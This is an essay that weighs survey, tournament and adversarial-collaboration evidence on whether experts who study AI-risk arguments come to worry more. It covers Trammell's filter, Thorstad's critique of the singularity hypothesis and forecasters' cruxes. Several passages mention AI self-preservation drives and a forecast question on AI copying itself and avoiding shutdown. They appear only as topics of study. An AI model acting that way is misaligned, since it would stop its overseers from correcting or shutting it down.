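Respondents who knew the safety terms were more likely to hold the "agent" view. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) at least fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others. Among those who knew the term "instrumental convergence" well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the others.

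The correlation between how well people said they knew the concept of instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse one. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other, which is only about 5%. With a sample of 111, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40.

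### How much rests on a few people

The gap between 15% and 41% depends on a small group. Only 23% of respondents, about 26 people, knew scalable oversight that well, and 15% of 26 is about four people.

Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, or ten people at most, and most of them came from ERA. People who join a fellowship on AI safety learn its vocabulary and usually worry before they apply. The safety researchers' average scores all fall on exact sevenths, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. Their average on the off-switch statement was so low that none of them can have agreed with it, so if all seven were among the 26, leaving them out would raise the 15% to about 21%.

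These are the average scores on four of the statements, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 5 means "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

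The last statement comes closest to instrumental convergence, and the three groups nearly agree about it. They disagree much more about whether existing methods can produce AGI, which Field defined as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. This suggests that many academics are calm because they doubt that present methods can produce it, and that an essay on instrumental convergence wouldn't remove that doubt. The evidence is tentative because the survey included so few safety researchers.

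The quiz also tests vocabulary more than understanding. Only 37% of respondents knew even a little about the term for why advanced AI might develop self-preservation drives, but 51% agreed that such drives will emerge. Machine learning terms have the same problem. "Empirical risk minimization" roughly means choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data, which many respondents do at work, but 43% had at most heard of the term.

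AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had a much larger sample, gives less support to the idea that knowledge leads to worry. Researchers who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of catastrophe as everyone else. Neither survey can rule out nonresponse bias, which Field acknowledges. If researchers who had read the safety literature and thought it was nonsense mostly ignored his email, knowledge and worry would be correlated in his sample even if they weren't among researchers as a whole.

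### Does reading change anyone's mind?

Even if the link is real, reading the arguments could make people worry, or people who already worry could be more likely to read them. What people want may also influence what they believe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon were much more likely to think it would have a working off switch than those who never wanted anyone to build it, and one of the strongest correlations in the survey was between the pace of development people wanted and how serious they thought the risk was.

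Field's survey included an experiment that could help distinguish between these explanations. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. One by Stuart Russell explained the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals, one by Bill Joy warned about several technologies, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth, from *WIRED*, served as a control and mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk.

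They found Russell's passage the most convincing, and worry rose slightly overall, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander got a similar result with longer essays and different readers. His *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) found little evidence that any of his essays on AI risk was more persuasive than another, though he thought the data were too noisy to be sure.

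Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the safety literature. His experiment doesn't support that, since people hardly changed their views after reading a little of it. But the experiment is also weak evidence against his claim, because only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, and the reading took less than five minutes. Someone who became worried after a year of study could reasonably say that a short excerpt wouldn't have the same effect.

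Some respondents did read closely enough to object. One complained that a passage extrapolated naively from a graph, and pointed out that by the same logic, Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years) would eventually lead to impossibly small transistors. Supporters of the argument may have a good answer, but the respondent would only see it if he kept reading, and his objection gave him a reason to stop.

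### Trammell's filter

The economist Philip Trammell thinks this is how a group can come to believe that everyone who understands its arguments agrees with it. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes his reasoning, which applies to any unusual claim. His two examples are that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money and that Sikhism is true.

1. Someone hears a first round of arguments. How convincing they seem depends on how strong they really are, plus a random error that differs from person to person.
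2. If they don't seem convincing enough, the listener stops and gets on with something else.
3. If they do, the listener explains what still seems wrong, and the supporters reply with a second round. Then the same thing happens again.

After a few rounds of argument, most of the people still listening believe the claim. Supporters can then truthfully say that most people who have studied the arguments in depth agree with them, but only people who liked the earlier arguments heard the deeper ones. Trammell thinks that most people in a random sample might remain unconvinced after hearing all the arguments.

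Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of five rounds of argument. If 60% of listeners stay after each round, about 78 remain at the end (0.6⁵ ≈ 8%). If 90% stay each time, about 590 remain. Those who remain believe the claim in both cases, so an outsider who meets only them will find the same conviction whether the arguments impressed nearly everyone or hardly anyone. Their conviction therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

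The share who stayed is much better evidence. Suppose good arguments keep 90% of their listeners in each round and bad ones keep 60%. Someone picked at random from the original 1,000 is then about 7.6 times as likely to stay to the end if the arguments are good, and about 2.2 times as likely to drop out if they are bad.

Nobody has this number for superintelligence. Field's respondents who knew "a little" about instrumental convergence may have still been learning about it, or they may have read one article, disliked it and stopped. A survey would have to ask people what they had read, when they stopped and why to tell these two groups apart.

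Trammell's filter also applies to true claims. Someone unconvinced by the first lecture on a correct but surprising theory may skip the second. So the filter makes worried people's agreement with one another weak evidence that they are right, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

### When every objection looks wrong

Trammell's other case is more unsettling. The argument for a claim is a long chain of steps, each of which seems plausible to most people. Suppose there are five steps, and 80% of the people who reach each step accept it. Starting with 1,000 people, the result is as follows:

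| Step | People who reach it | People who reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 2 | 800 | 160 |
| 3 | 640 | 128 |
| 4 | 512 | 102 |
| 5 | 410 | 82 |

Only 328 people, about 33%, accept the whole chain. The other 672 are sceptics, but they disagree about which step is wrong. A believer who argues with one of them will find that 80% of people side with the believer on the disputed step. The same will happen with the next sceptic, who disputes a different step. After ten such conversations, the believer may reasonably feel that the critics have no good objections, even though two thirds of people reject the conclusion.

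Both sides can be reasonable. The argument for danger from superintelligence has five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the earlier ones, most people are right to accept each premise, but the conclusion has only a 33% chance of being true. Majority support for each premise also wouldn't show that a majority accepts the whole argument.

The 33% figure assumes that people's judgements of the five steps are independent. The true share could be anywhere from zero, if a different fifth of the public rejected each step, to 80%, if the same fifth rejected all five. Field's clusters suggest that judgements about AI are somewhat correlated. In 2016, Alexander similarly wondered on Slate Star Codex whether readers who became more convinced of the risk in general had raised their probability for every step at once. So the real figure is probably above 33%, but no one has asked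 a random sample of researchers to judge the steps one by one.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much an outsider can learn from this. One of them, 1a3orn, thought the filter could favour bad ideas. If an early part of a doctrine is silly, the people most able to refute the later parts will leave before they get there, much as an absurd email from a Nigerian prince draws replies from only the most gullible people. A rude leader has a similar effect, because fewer critics bother to read him. 1a3orn added that this can happen without anyone intending it.

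Another, Raemon, had resisted the arguments for AI risk for a while, suspecting that clever people could make a complicated argument convincing even if it was false. Over four years, Raemon read the critics, including Robin Hanson, and found that they didn't seem to understand the main points, which helped change Raemon's mind. This is better evidence than the agreement of believers, because it comes from examining the other side. But someone would have the same experience in Trammell's second case, where each critic gets stuck on a step that seems obvious to nearly everyone else. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought that selection was too strong for arguments to provide much evidence.

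Noosphere89 argues that in some fields a few people are far better than everyone else, so a small, isolated group could be right while others can't follow it. From outside, it would look just like a group that had fooled itself. That defence suits pure mathematics or theoretical physics better than machine learning. Noosphere89 quotes a passage that calls experiments and engineering "enormously influential" in machine learning, and an ordinary competent engineer can check an experiment.

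### Filtered arguments and filtered careers

The arguments are filtered too, as the forecaster Nuño Sempere has pointed out about AI risk. Worried people spend years improving the case for worry, while those who find the subject unconvincing usually work on something else, so the best counterargument may never have been written. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* gives homeopathy as an example. Its author doesn't believe in homeopathy but expects a homeopath would sound much more knowledgeable in a public debate.

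AI Impacts informally surveyed the American public to test several arguments for AI risk, and a commenter noticed that adding counterarguments "dramatically reverses the sign" of their effect. The commenter suggested following each counterargument with a response, but feared that this might flip the sign again. If people tend to side with whoever spoke last, someone who has read mainly worried authors will be worried, and their worry is little evidence of who is right.

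A worried person can reply that the other side has plenty of money. *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, a 2025 episode of the podcast Into AI Safety, puts 2024 spending on AI safety at about $180 million and private investment in AI at about $150 billion. If a decisive refutation existed, some of those investors would surely want it. This is a fair point, but investors mostly pay engineers to build products. As long as an argument doesn't affect sales or bring regulation, it costs a company less to ignore it than to refute it.

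People's existing beliefs also affect which subjects they become experts in. *The Paradox of Expert Opinion* notes that 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents to the same survey of philosophers. If studying philosophy of religion changed nobody's mind, theists would have to be about 12 times as likely as other philosophers to specialise in it.

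The post argues that such selection would happen even if all experts were perfectly rational and started with the same beliefs. They would come across different evidence by chance, and each would choose the field where research seemed most valuable. AI safety research would seem more valuable to someone who already thought AI was dangerous, so the people who entered the field would on average have seen more of the alarming evidence. One commenter objected that rational people who knew each other to be rational would share what they knew and end up agreeing. The reply was that nobody can communicate all their beliefs faster than others form new ones.

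Another commenter disputed the examples, arguing that physicists reliably reach a consensus once good evidence comes in. String theorists may start out too fond of string theory, but an experiment could eventually correct them. This makes the comparison worse for superintelligence, because no experiment can correct a similar bias before someone builds one.

Career changes can also lower the share of worried people in the less worried professions. Suppose 20 out of 100 forecasters come to think AI is seriously dangerous, and ten of those leave to work on AI safety. The worried share of the remaining forecasters falls from 20% to 11%, while the safety researchers gain ten worried colleagues. The move widens the gap between the professions without changing anyone's mind. So when superforecasters put the risk lower than safety researchers do, some of the difference may come from worried forecasters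 leaving for safety work. It is unclear how much, because nobody has tracked how many forecasters move.

### A sceptic who has read the arguments

Unfamiliarity with the arguments doesn't explain all scepticism about AI risk. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the risk is much lower than most people in the debate believe. He used to work at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford, and he reviewed Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI for Open Philanthropy.

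Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. For the sake of argument, he grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may come close to human intelligence. He disputes only Chalmers's amplification premise, which is that rapid growth in intelligence will follow, and he gives five reasons.

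- **The claim is extraordinary.** It needs correspondingly strong evidence, and the fact that explosive growth is physically possible isn't enough.
- **Good ideas become harder to find.** US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation.
- **One bottleneck can slow everything.** If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but not the last tenth, the whole process can only become ten times faster.
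- **Machines need physical things.** Energy, minerals and factories all take time to supply, and transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought only steady, linear gains in performance.

Thorstad then examines Chalmers's opposing argument, which requires returns to stay high over many generations of machines. Thorstad finds only one observation in support of this, that the small difference between Turing and an average person led to the computer. He objects that one case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, is not evidence about later ones. He also points out that Turing may have had contemporaries who were more intelligent but much worse at designing machines.

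Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a more elaborate model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort spent on improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort each further gain takes. If a machine's effort rises in proportion to its intelligence *I* and recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of growth is proportional to *I*, so growth is exponential but could be slow. To get an explosion, Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, which makes the rate proportional to *I*². In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

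Bostrom cites Moore's law as evidence that recalcitrance falls, assuming that computers doubled in capability every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that the effort wasn't constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, and the industry kept up only by spending far more money and hiring far more people. He also denies that more transistors mean proportionately more intelligence, since computers would then have become 33 million times more intelligent in 50 years.

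This is a strong criticism of Bostrom's use of Moore's law, but Bostrom's side has a possible answer in the same history. Chip makers kept the doubling going by adding researchers. If AI systems could do research, a company could copy them far faster than any chip maker could hire, and this might make up for the falling productivity. Thorstad answers that ideas run out because of the problem, regardless of who is working on it. That is true, but it leaves open whether the extra researchers would be enough to overcome the difficulty. His performance figures also date from before ChatGPT.

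Thorstad has engaged with the arguments. He says that, as far as he knows, he covered every detailed suggestion in the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book. He also took some account of disagreement, though his conclusion stayed the same. In 2022 he wrote that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis "should be uncontroversial". The journal version, *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), adds "though others may disagree" and calls the growth assumptions "undersupported", where he had earlier called them "implausible".

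One response for worried readers is that Thorstad attacks too strong a claim. The abstract of *rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one and argues that the weak one is "nearly as worrisome" for safety. In the podcast interview, Thorstad complains about this kind of retreat, because he says everyone used to agree that the hypothesis was about accelerating growth to far beyond the human level. He is entitled to hold people to what they wrote, but an outsider wants to know whether AI is dangerous, and a system that overtook humans over 30 years without an intelligence explosion might still have harmful goals.

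Worried people can also say that Thorstad hasn't read the best arguments. He told Into AI Safety that he was tired of people asking him to answer forum posts and chat messages, and that around 2021 the singularity hypothesis was the only argument of its kind with enough academic backing to deserve a reply. Since worried people published much of their case on forums, he may have missed some of it. But he later took up another argument in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), which examines the mathematical results that people use to argue that AI agents would seek power. If critics have to answer every new argument before they count as having engaged, only people who agree will ever count.

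One sceptic can't show how many others would stay sceptical after the same amount of reading, but Thorstad's case is useful because he was paid to study the arguments. He took a research post in Oxford in 2020 and describes his entry into the field as "mostly a job". Effective altruists supplied most of the money for that post, and he has since had grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so his funders had no obvious wish for him to be sceptical. He is now writing a book against some of their main ideas, which gives him more of a stake in staying sceptical. A volunteer who found the early arguments as weak as he did would probably have stopped reading, and so been removed by Trammell's filter, but Thorstad read on because he had a salary. To find out how hearing all the arguments affects people's views, researchers would need to pay many more unconvinced people to stay, as some have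 done in debates that kept both sides talking for weeks.

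## Do sceptics and worried experts converge when they argue at length?

If sceptics are calm because they haven't heard the arguments, a long debate should make them more worried. If Trammell's filter is the better explanation, sceptics who are paid to keep listening should mostly stay sceptical. Field's reading experiment was too short to distinguish between these explanations.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran two much longer tests, in 2022 and 2023. In both, the sceptics hardly changed their views, and the two sides were still far apart at the end.

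### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts specialised in different dangers, and only about 30 forecast as AI experts. Participants estimated the chance of various disasters by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Over four stages they refined their forecasts and reasons in teams, and each team summarised its members' main arguments. Prizes for good explanations gave people a reason to share their best arguments.

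Rewarding accuracy was harder, because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner. For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, recommend measures of this kind for topics that "resist objective scoring". Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and guesses that the median forecast will be 0.5% among superforecasters and 4% among AI experts. If the actual medians are 0.38% and 3%, she scores well because both guesses are close, whether or not her own 1% is sensible. People who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether they are better at forecasting the year 2100.

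These were the median estimates for AI. "Catastrophe" means AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, and "extinction" means it leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
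| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was about six times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction was about eight times as high. Dividing each group's extinction median by its catastrophe median suggests, very roughly, that superforecasters expected 18% of catastrophes to end in extinction and experts expected 25%. So the two groups disagreed mostly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and much less about whether a catastrophe would lead to extinction.

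The superforecasters took the risk from AI seriously. They thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, though only half as likely to cause a catastrophe. Asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 between the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reports "minimal convergence of beliefs" over the tournament's four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and do so more freely when they won't soon be embarrassed by a result. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range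 ones, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long range.

The first of these observations is weak support. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2060 and thinks it will be deadly should make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100, even if they have weighed the evidence perfectly. The second is stronger support, because people who misjudge how worried others are have probably been talking mostly to people who agree with them.

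Reciprocal scoring also seemed to favour the calm. Among the fifth of superforecasters with the best scores, the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 0.088%. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. It is tempting to conclude that better judges worry less, but the top fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters also owed their higher scores to predicting one another. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and Hadshar suggests that they may have had an advantage because they are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. (On questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found the two groups about equally accurate.)

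### What participants complained about

Several people doubted that the tournament had tested the arguments properly. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, collects some of their complaints. Damien Laird saw comments and messages within teams decline over the months. Peter McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and admitted he had been unprepared to explain his own view to smart people who thought recent AI was mostly hype. Alexander, who read the results, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for extinction risk before, possibly including "AI experts" who worked on things like robot arms.

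Sceptics complained too. One thought that most of the worried camp had only a surface understanding of machine learning and hadn't addressed their critics' arguments. A biology expert had little to add about AI, so they went along with everyone else's forecasts.

If these complaints are fair, many participants may have spent only a few hours of the four-month tournament in serious argument about AI. The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, which OpenAI released a month after the tournament closed. So the tournament shows that a large group didn't converge under ordinary conditions, but a defender of the arguments could still say that hardly any participants had heard them put well.

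### Eleven against eleven

The Institute designed its second test partly to answer that defence. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. It ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023, with 11 sceptics and 11 worried participants.

The sceptics had all put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. For the worried side, the Institute looked for people it expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. It started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. Several of these people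 had strong forecasting records.

The organisers paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31. Sceptics began by reading Karnofsky's essays on why this could be the most important century and other material that Open Philanthropy staff recommended. Most also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. Everyone argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with one opponent, in which they had to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a person's view on the larger dispute.

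The larger dispute was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues defined this as human extinction or a collapse that keeps the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This definition is narrower than the usual meaning of existential risk because it excludes a prosperous world under permanent machine rule.

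The median sceptic moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant from 25% to 20%. The worried median was 250 times the sceptical median at the start and 167 times at the end. But the sceptics' average fell, from 0.54% to 0.46%.

Even this small change had little to do with the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said it was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from the sceptics, which was a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived. Among the sceptics, one corrected a typing error, five raised their estimates, and four lowered them.

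Both sides could explain what the other believed. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side, each camp's summary of its opponents' arguments closely matched what the opponents had written. This is a decent test of understanding, though a person can learn to state an argument without understanding why others find it convincing, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

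The two lists also contain the same argument in opposite directions. Sceptics wrote that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while some of the worried group wrote that many would have to go right for it to survive. If each of five steps has an 80% chance, someone who thinks extinction requires all five will put the chance of extinction at 33%, and someone who thinks survival requires all five will put it at 67%. Two people could therefore agree about how hard each step is and still give very different estimates, because they disagree about whether humanity survives or dies out by default.

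### Questions that 2030 will answer

The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and chose a few for hour-long forecasts. All but one of these questions will have an answer by about 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the event happened.

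The best question for reducing disagreement was whether an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, such as METR, would find by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the outside world. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the question's effect with a sceptic they call Blake and a worried participant they call Yael.

| | Blake's estimate | Yael's estimate | Gap |
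|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If METR finds these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Rosenberg and colleagues combine these into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than today. On the logarithmic scale that Rosenberg and colleagues use to measure disagreement, the reduction is about 5%.

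Even that 5% depends on whose odds one uses. With Yael's own 31.5% probability that METR will find these abilities, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now. This follows from the rules of probability, because if Yael expected new evidence to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it already. The expected gap shrinks only if Yael's 31.5% is too high. Any narrowing would also come mainly from METR not finding the abilities, since an alarming discovery would worry Yael far more than Blake and widen the gap.

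Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if METR made the discovery, but thought the discovery only 1% likely. Someone with a low estimate can't consistently think a large increase is likely. A person at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to ending up at 1% or higher, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

Some popular topics made no difference to the median member of either camp, including whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. The only question with a later date was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants said that such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely and four saw no effect. Some thought it would show that people could control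 very capable machines, and others that dangerous machines were coming.

Each camp would be most influenced by people like themselves. If three of five well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates by 2030, the median worried participant would drop from 25% to 6%, and the median sceptic wouldn't move. If the typical superforecaster from the tournament went up to at least 5%, the median sceptic would rise to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people assume that when someone whose reasoning they trust changes their mind, that person must have learned something new. But it also means neither camp thought the other was worth deferring to, even after two months of conversation. One sceptic said the alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so he wasn't sure he should follow them if they changed their minds.

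### The next thousand years

The two camps agreed about more of the distant future than you would expect from their headline numbers. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median member of the worried group gave 88%. So they agreed on something close to Chalmers's equivalence premise.

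The two groups disagreed about what would follow. The median estimate of the year by which AI would have displaced humans as the main force determining the future was 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics, three of whom said "never". Sceptics expected a long tail of important tasks that would still need people, slow progress in robotics, and delays before businesses adopted AI. They also doubted that AI would acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone.

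At one participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of disasters over a longer period. These were extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Worried participants | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

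(These are medians, so the periods don't have to add up to the total.)

The last row covers a wider set of disasters as well as a longer period, so it doesn't by itself show that the camps differ mostly about timing. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's figure at the end of the project was 167 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of disasters by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and over a thousand years only 1.3 times. Measured as a ratio, most of the gap closes when disasters that humanity could survive are included. Measured in percentage points, the wider question increases the gap from 20 to 27, and only the longer period reduces it, to ten.

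Whichever measure is used, long-range expectations account for far more of the dispute than anything the camps expected to learn by 2030. But agreement about the year 3023 is weak evidence that the camps think alike, because nobody has practised forecasting that far ahead. A sceptic who gives 20% to the 800 years after 2200 may only mean that almost anything could happen in that time.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the two groups' forecasts rested on different starting points. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group trusted such arguments more, and began from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones. Eighty hours of discussion may be enough for people to learn what their opponents think about METR's tests, but not to change how much they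 trust many-step arguments.

The camps may also have differed in temperament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that sceptics spent longer on each question and met more deadlines, and that some early reviewers guessed the worried group would score higher on openness to experience. Nobody gave the participants a personality test to check that guess.

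### Chosen for disagreeing

One objection is that the Institute picked people who were unlikely to change their minds. It wanted sceptics with estimates below 1% and worried people with estimates above 10%, so it left out everyone in between, who might have been the easiest to persuade. Failing to convince a random superforecaster would count against an argument much more than failing to convince one selected for rejecting it.

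The selection was stricter for the worried group than for the sceptics. The median superforecaster in the tournament had put the probability of extinction at 0.38%, so more than half of them would have met the sceptics' threshold. The median AI expert had said 3%, well below the worried group's estimates. But the sceptics had already spent four months in the tournament, and anyone persuaded during that time to go above 1% would presumably not have qualified.

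People who think the result is informative reply that a firm sceptic who starts at 0.1% because he has never heard the best arguments could easily move to 2% or 3% without coming to agree with the worried experts. They think 80 hours should have been long enough for him to find the flaws in his earlier thinking. They add that the tournament hadn't chosen its superforecasters for their scepticism, and those forecasters barely changed their estimates either.

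That reply is fairly convincing, because the two tests have different weaknesses. The tournament had a broad group of superforecasters but a poor discussion, and the collaboration had a much better discussion but a selected group. If ignorance were the main reason for scepticism, at least one of the tests should have made sceptics clearly more worried.

This supports part of Trammell's argument. Thorstad isn't the only sceptic who has studied the case for danger and stayed sceptical, so we can't safely assume that because people who chose to study the arguments are worried, anyone else who studied them would be too. But the worried participants also listened to capable opponents for weeks and mostly kept their views, so the sceptics' firmness is no better evidence that the danger is small than the worried group's firmness is that it is large. The worried group also put in less than half as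 many hours as the sceptics, so their views were tested less.

Neither test provides much evidence about machine learning researchers, even though the argument began over their supposed ignorance. Nine of the 11 sceptics in the collaboration were superforecasters. The Delphi study of late 2025 doesn't provide that evidence either, because all its participants already specialised in AI risk.

### Shorter encounters

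In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, a much better sample of the people worried writers want to reach. An interview is more like the early rounds of Trammell's process than a two-month debate, so it could show where researchers get stuck. However, a researcher who goes along with a polite interviewer may not think about the subject again, so agreement during an interview is weaker evidence than a changed forecast after 80 hours.

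In an even shorter study, AI Impacts tested written arguments on about 500 members of the American public, recruited through the online service Positly. Counterarguments reversed the arguments' effect, which is one reason to trust a debate more when both sides have weeks to answer.

One argument in the test was that experts give "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" to human extinction, and it seems to have made people less worried. A commenter on the results guessed that respondents had first given numbers higher than they believed, with a median of about 11%, and had then moved towards the experts' lower figure.

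## What counts as evidence for a claim that cannot be tested in advance?

The sceptics and worried participants who argued for eight weeks in 2023 expected to learn very little by 2030 that would bring their views closer together. Either the catastrophe itself or a long period of living with superintelligence without one would settle their dispute, but nobody can observe either before someone builds superintelligence.

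Surviving superintelligence would be only weak evidence about which experts had judged the risk correctly. Suppose one expert puts the risk of extinction at 10%, another puts it at 0.1%, and humanity survives. The first expert gave that outcome a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio is about 0.9. An outsider who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the first expert a 47% chance of being right. Extinction would favour the first expert by 100 to 1, but nobody would be alive to use that evidence.

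When a claim cannot be tested in advance, people have to rely on indirect evidence. They can ask how probable a worried expert and a sceptic would each have considered that evidence beforehand. Suppose the worried view gives an incident this year a probability of 0.9 and the sceptical view gives it 0.6. If the incident happens, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and someone who gave the worried view a 5% chance should raise it to about 7%. If it doesn't happen, the ratio is 0.1 to 0.4, or 0.25, and the 5% should fall to about 1.3%. On these numbers, a year without an incident should change the person's estimate more than an incident would.

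### Arguments, analogies, trends and tests

Clever people can produce a plausible argument for almost anything, so the existence of an argument that superintelligence is dangerous shouldn't surprise either camp. Worried experts expect its premises to survive years of criticism, while sceptics expect critics to find a step that depends on a guess.

A reader's comment on the forum LessWrong, under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, quotes Scott Alexander's retrospective on Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines. Cotra came fairly close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the true figure at 200%. Over five years, the first rate gives a nearly fourfold gain and the second a 243-fold gain. Sceptics who generally distrust complicated models were right in this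 case, although the mistake made advanced AI look further away than it was.

Historical analogies have a different weakness. Worried experts cite the species that died out after humans arrived, while sceptics cite the many technologies that people feared and then learned to manage. Both camps know this history and neither finds it surprising, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. They disagree about which cases resemble superintelligence, and more historical examples won't resolve that disagreement.

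Trends are more useful evidence, at least for the premises about capability. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, Grace and colleagues asked researchers whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or second half of their time working in it. The second half was chosen by 60% and the first by 17%. These answers count against sceptics who expected AI to stall. They don't help us decide between worried experts and sceptics who expect fast progress towards machines that do as people tell them, because both groups would have predicted the same answers.

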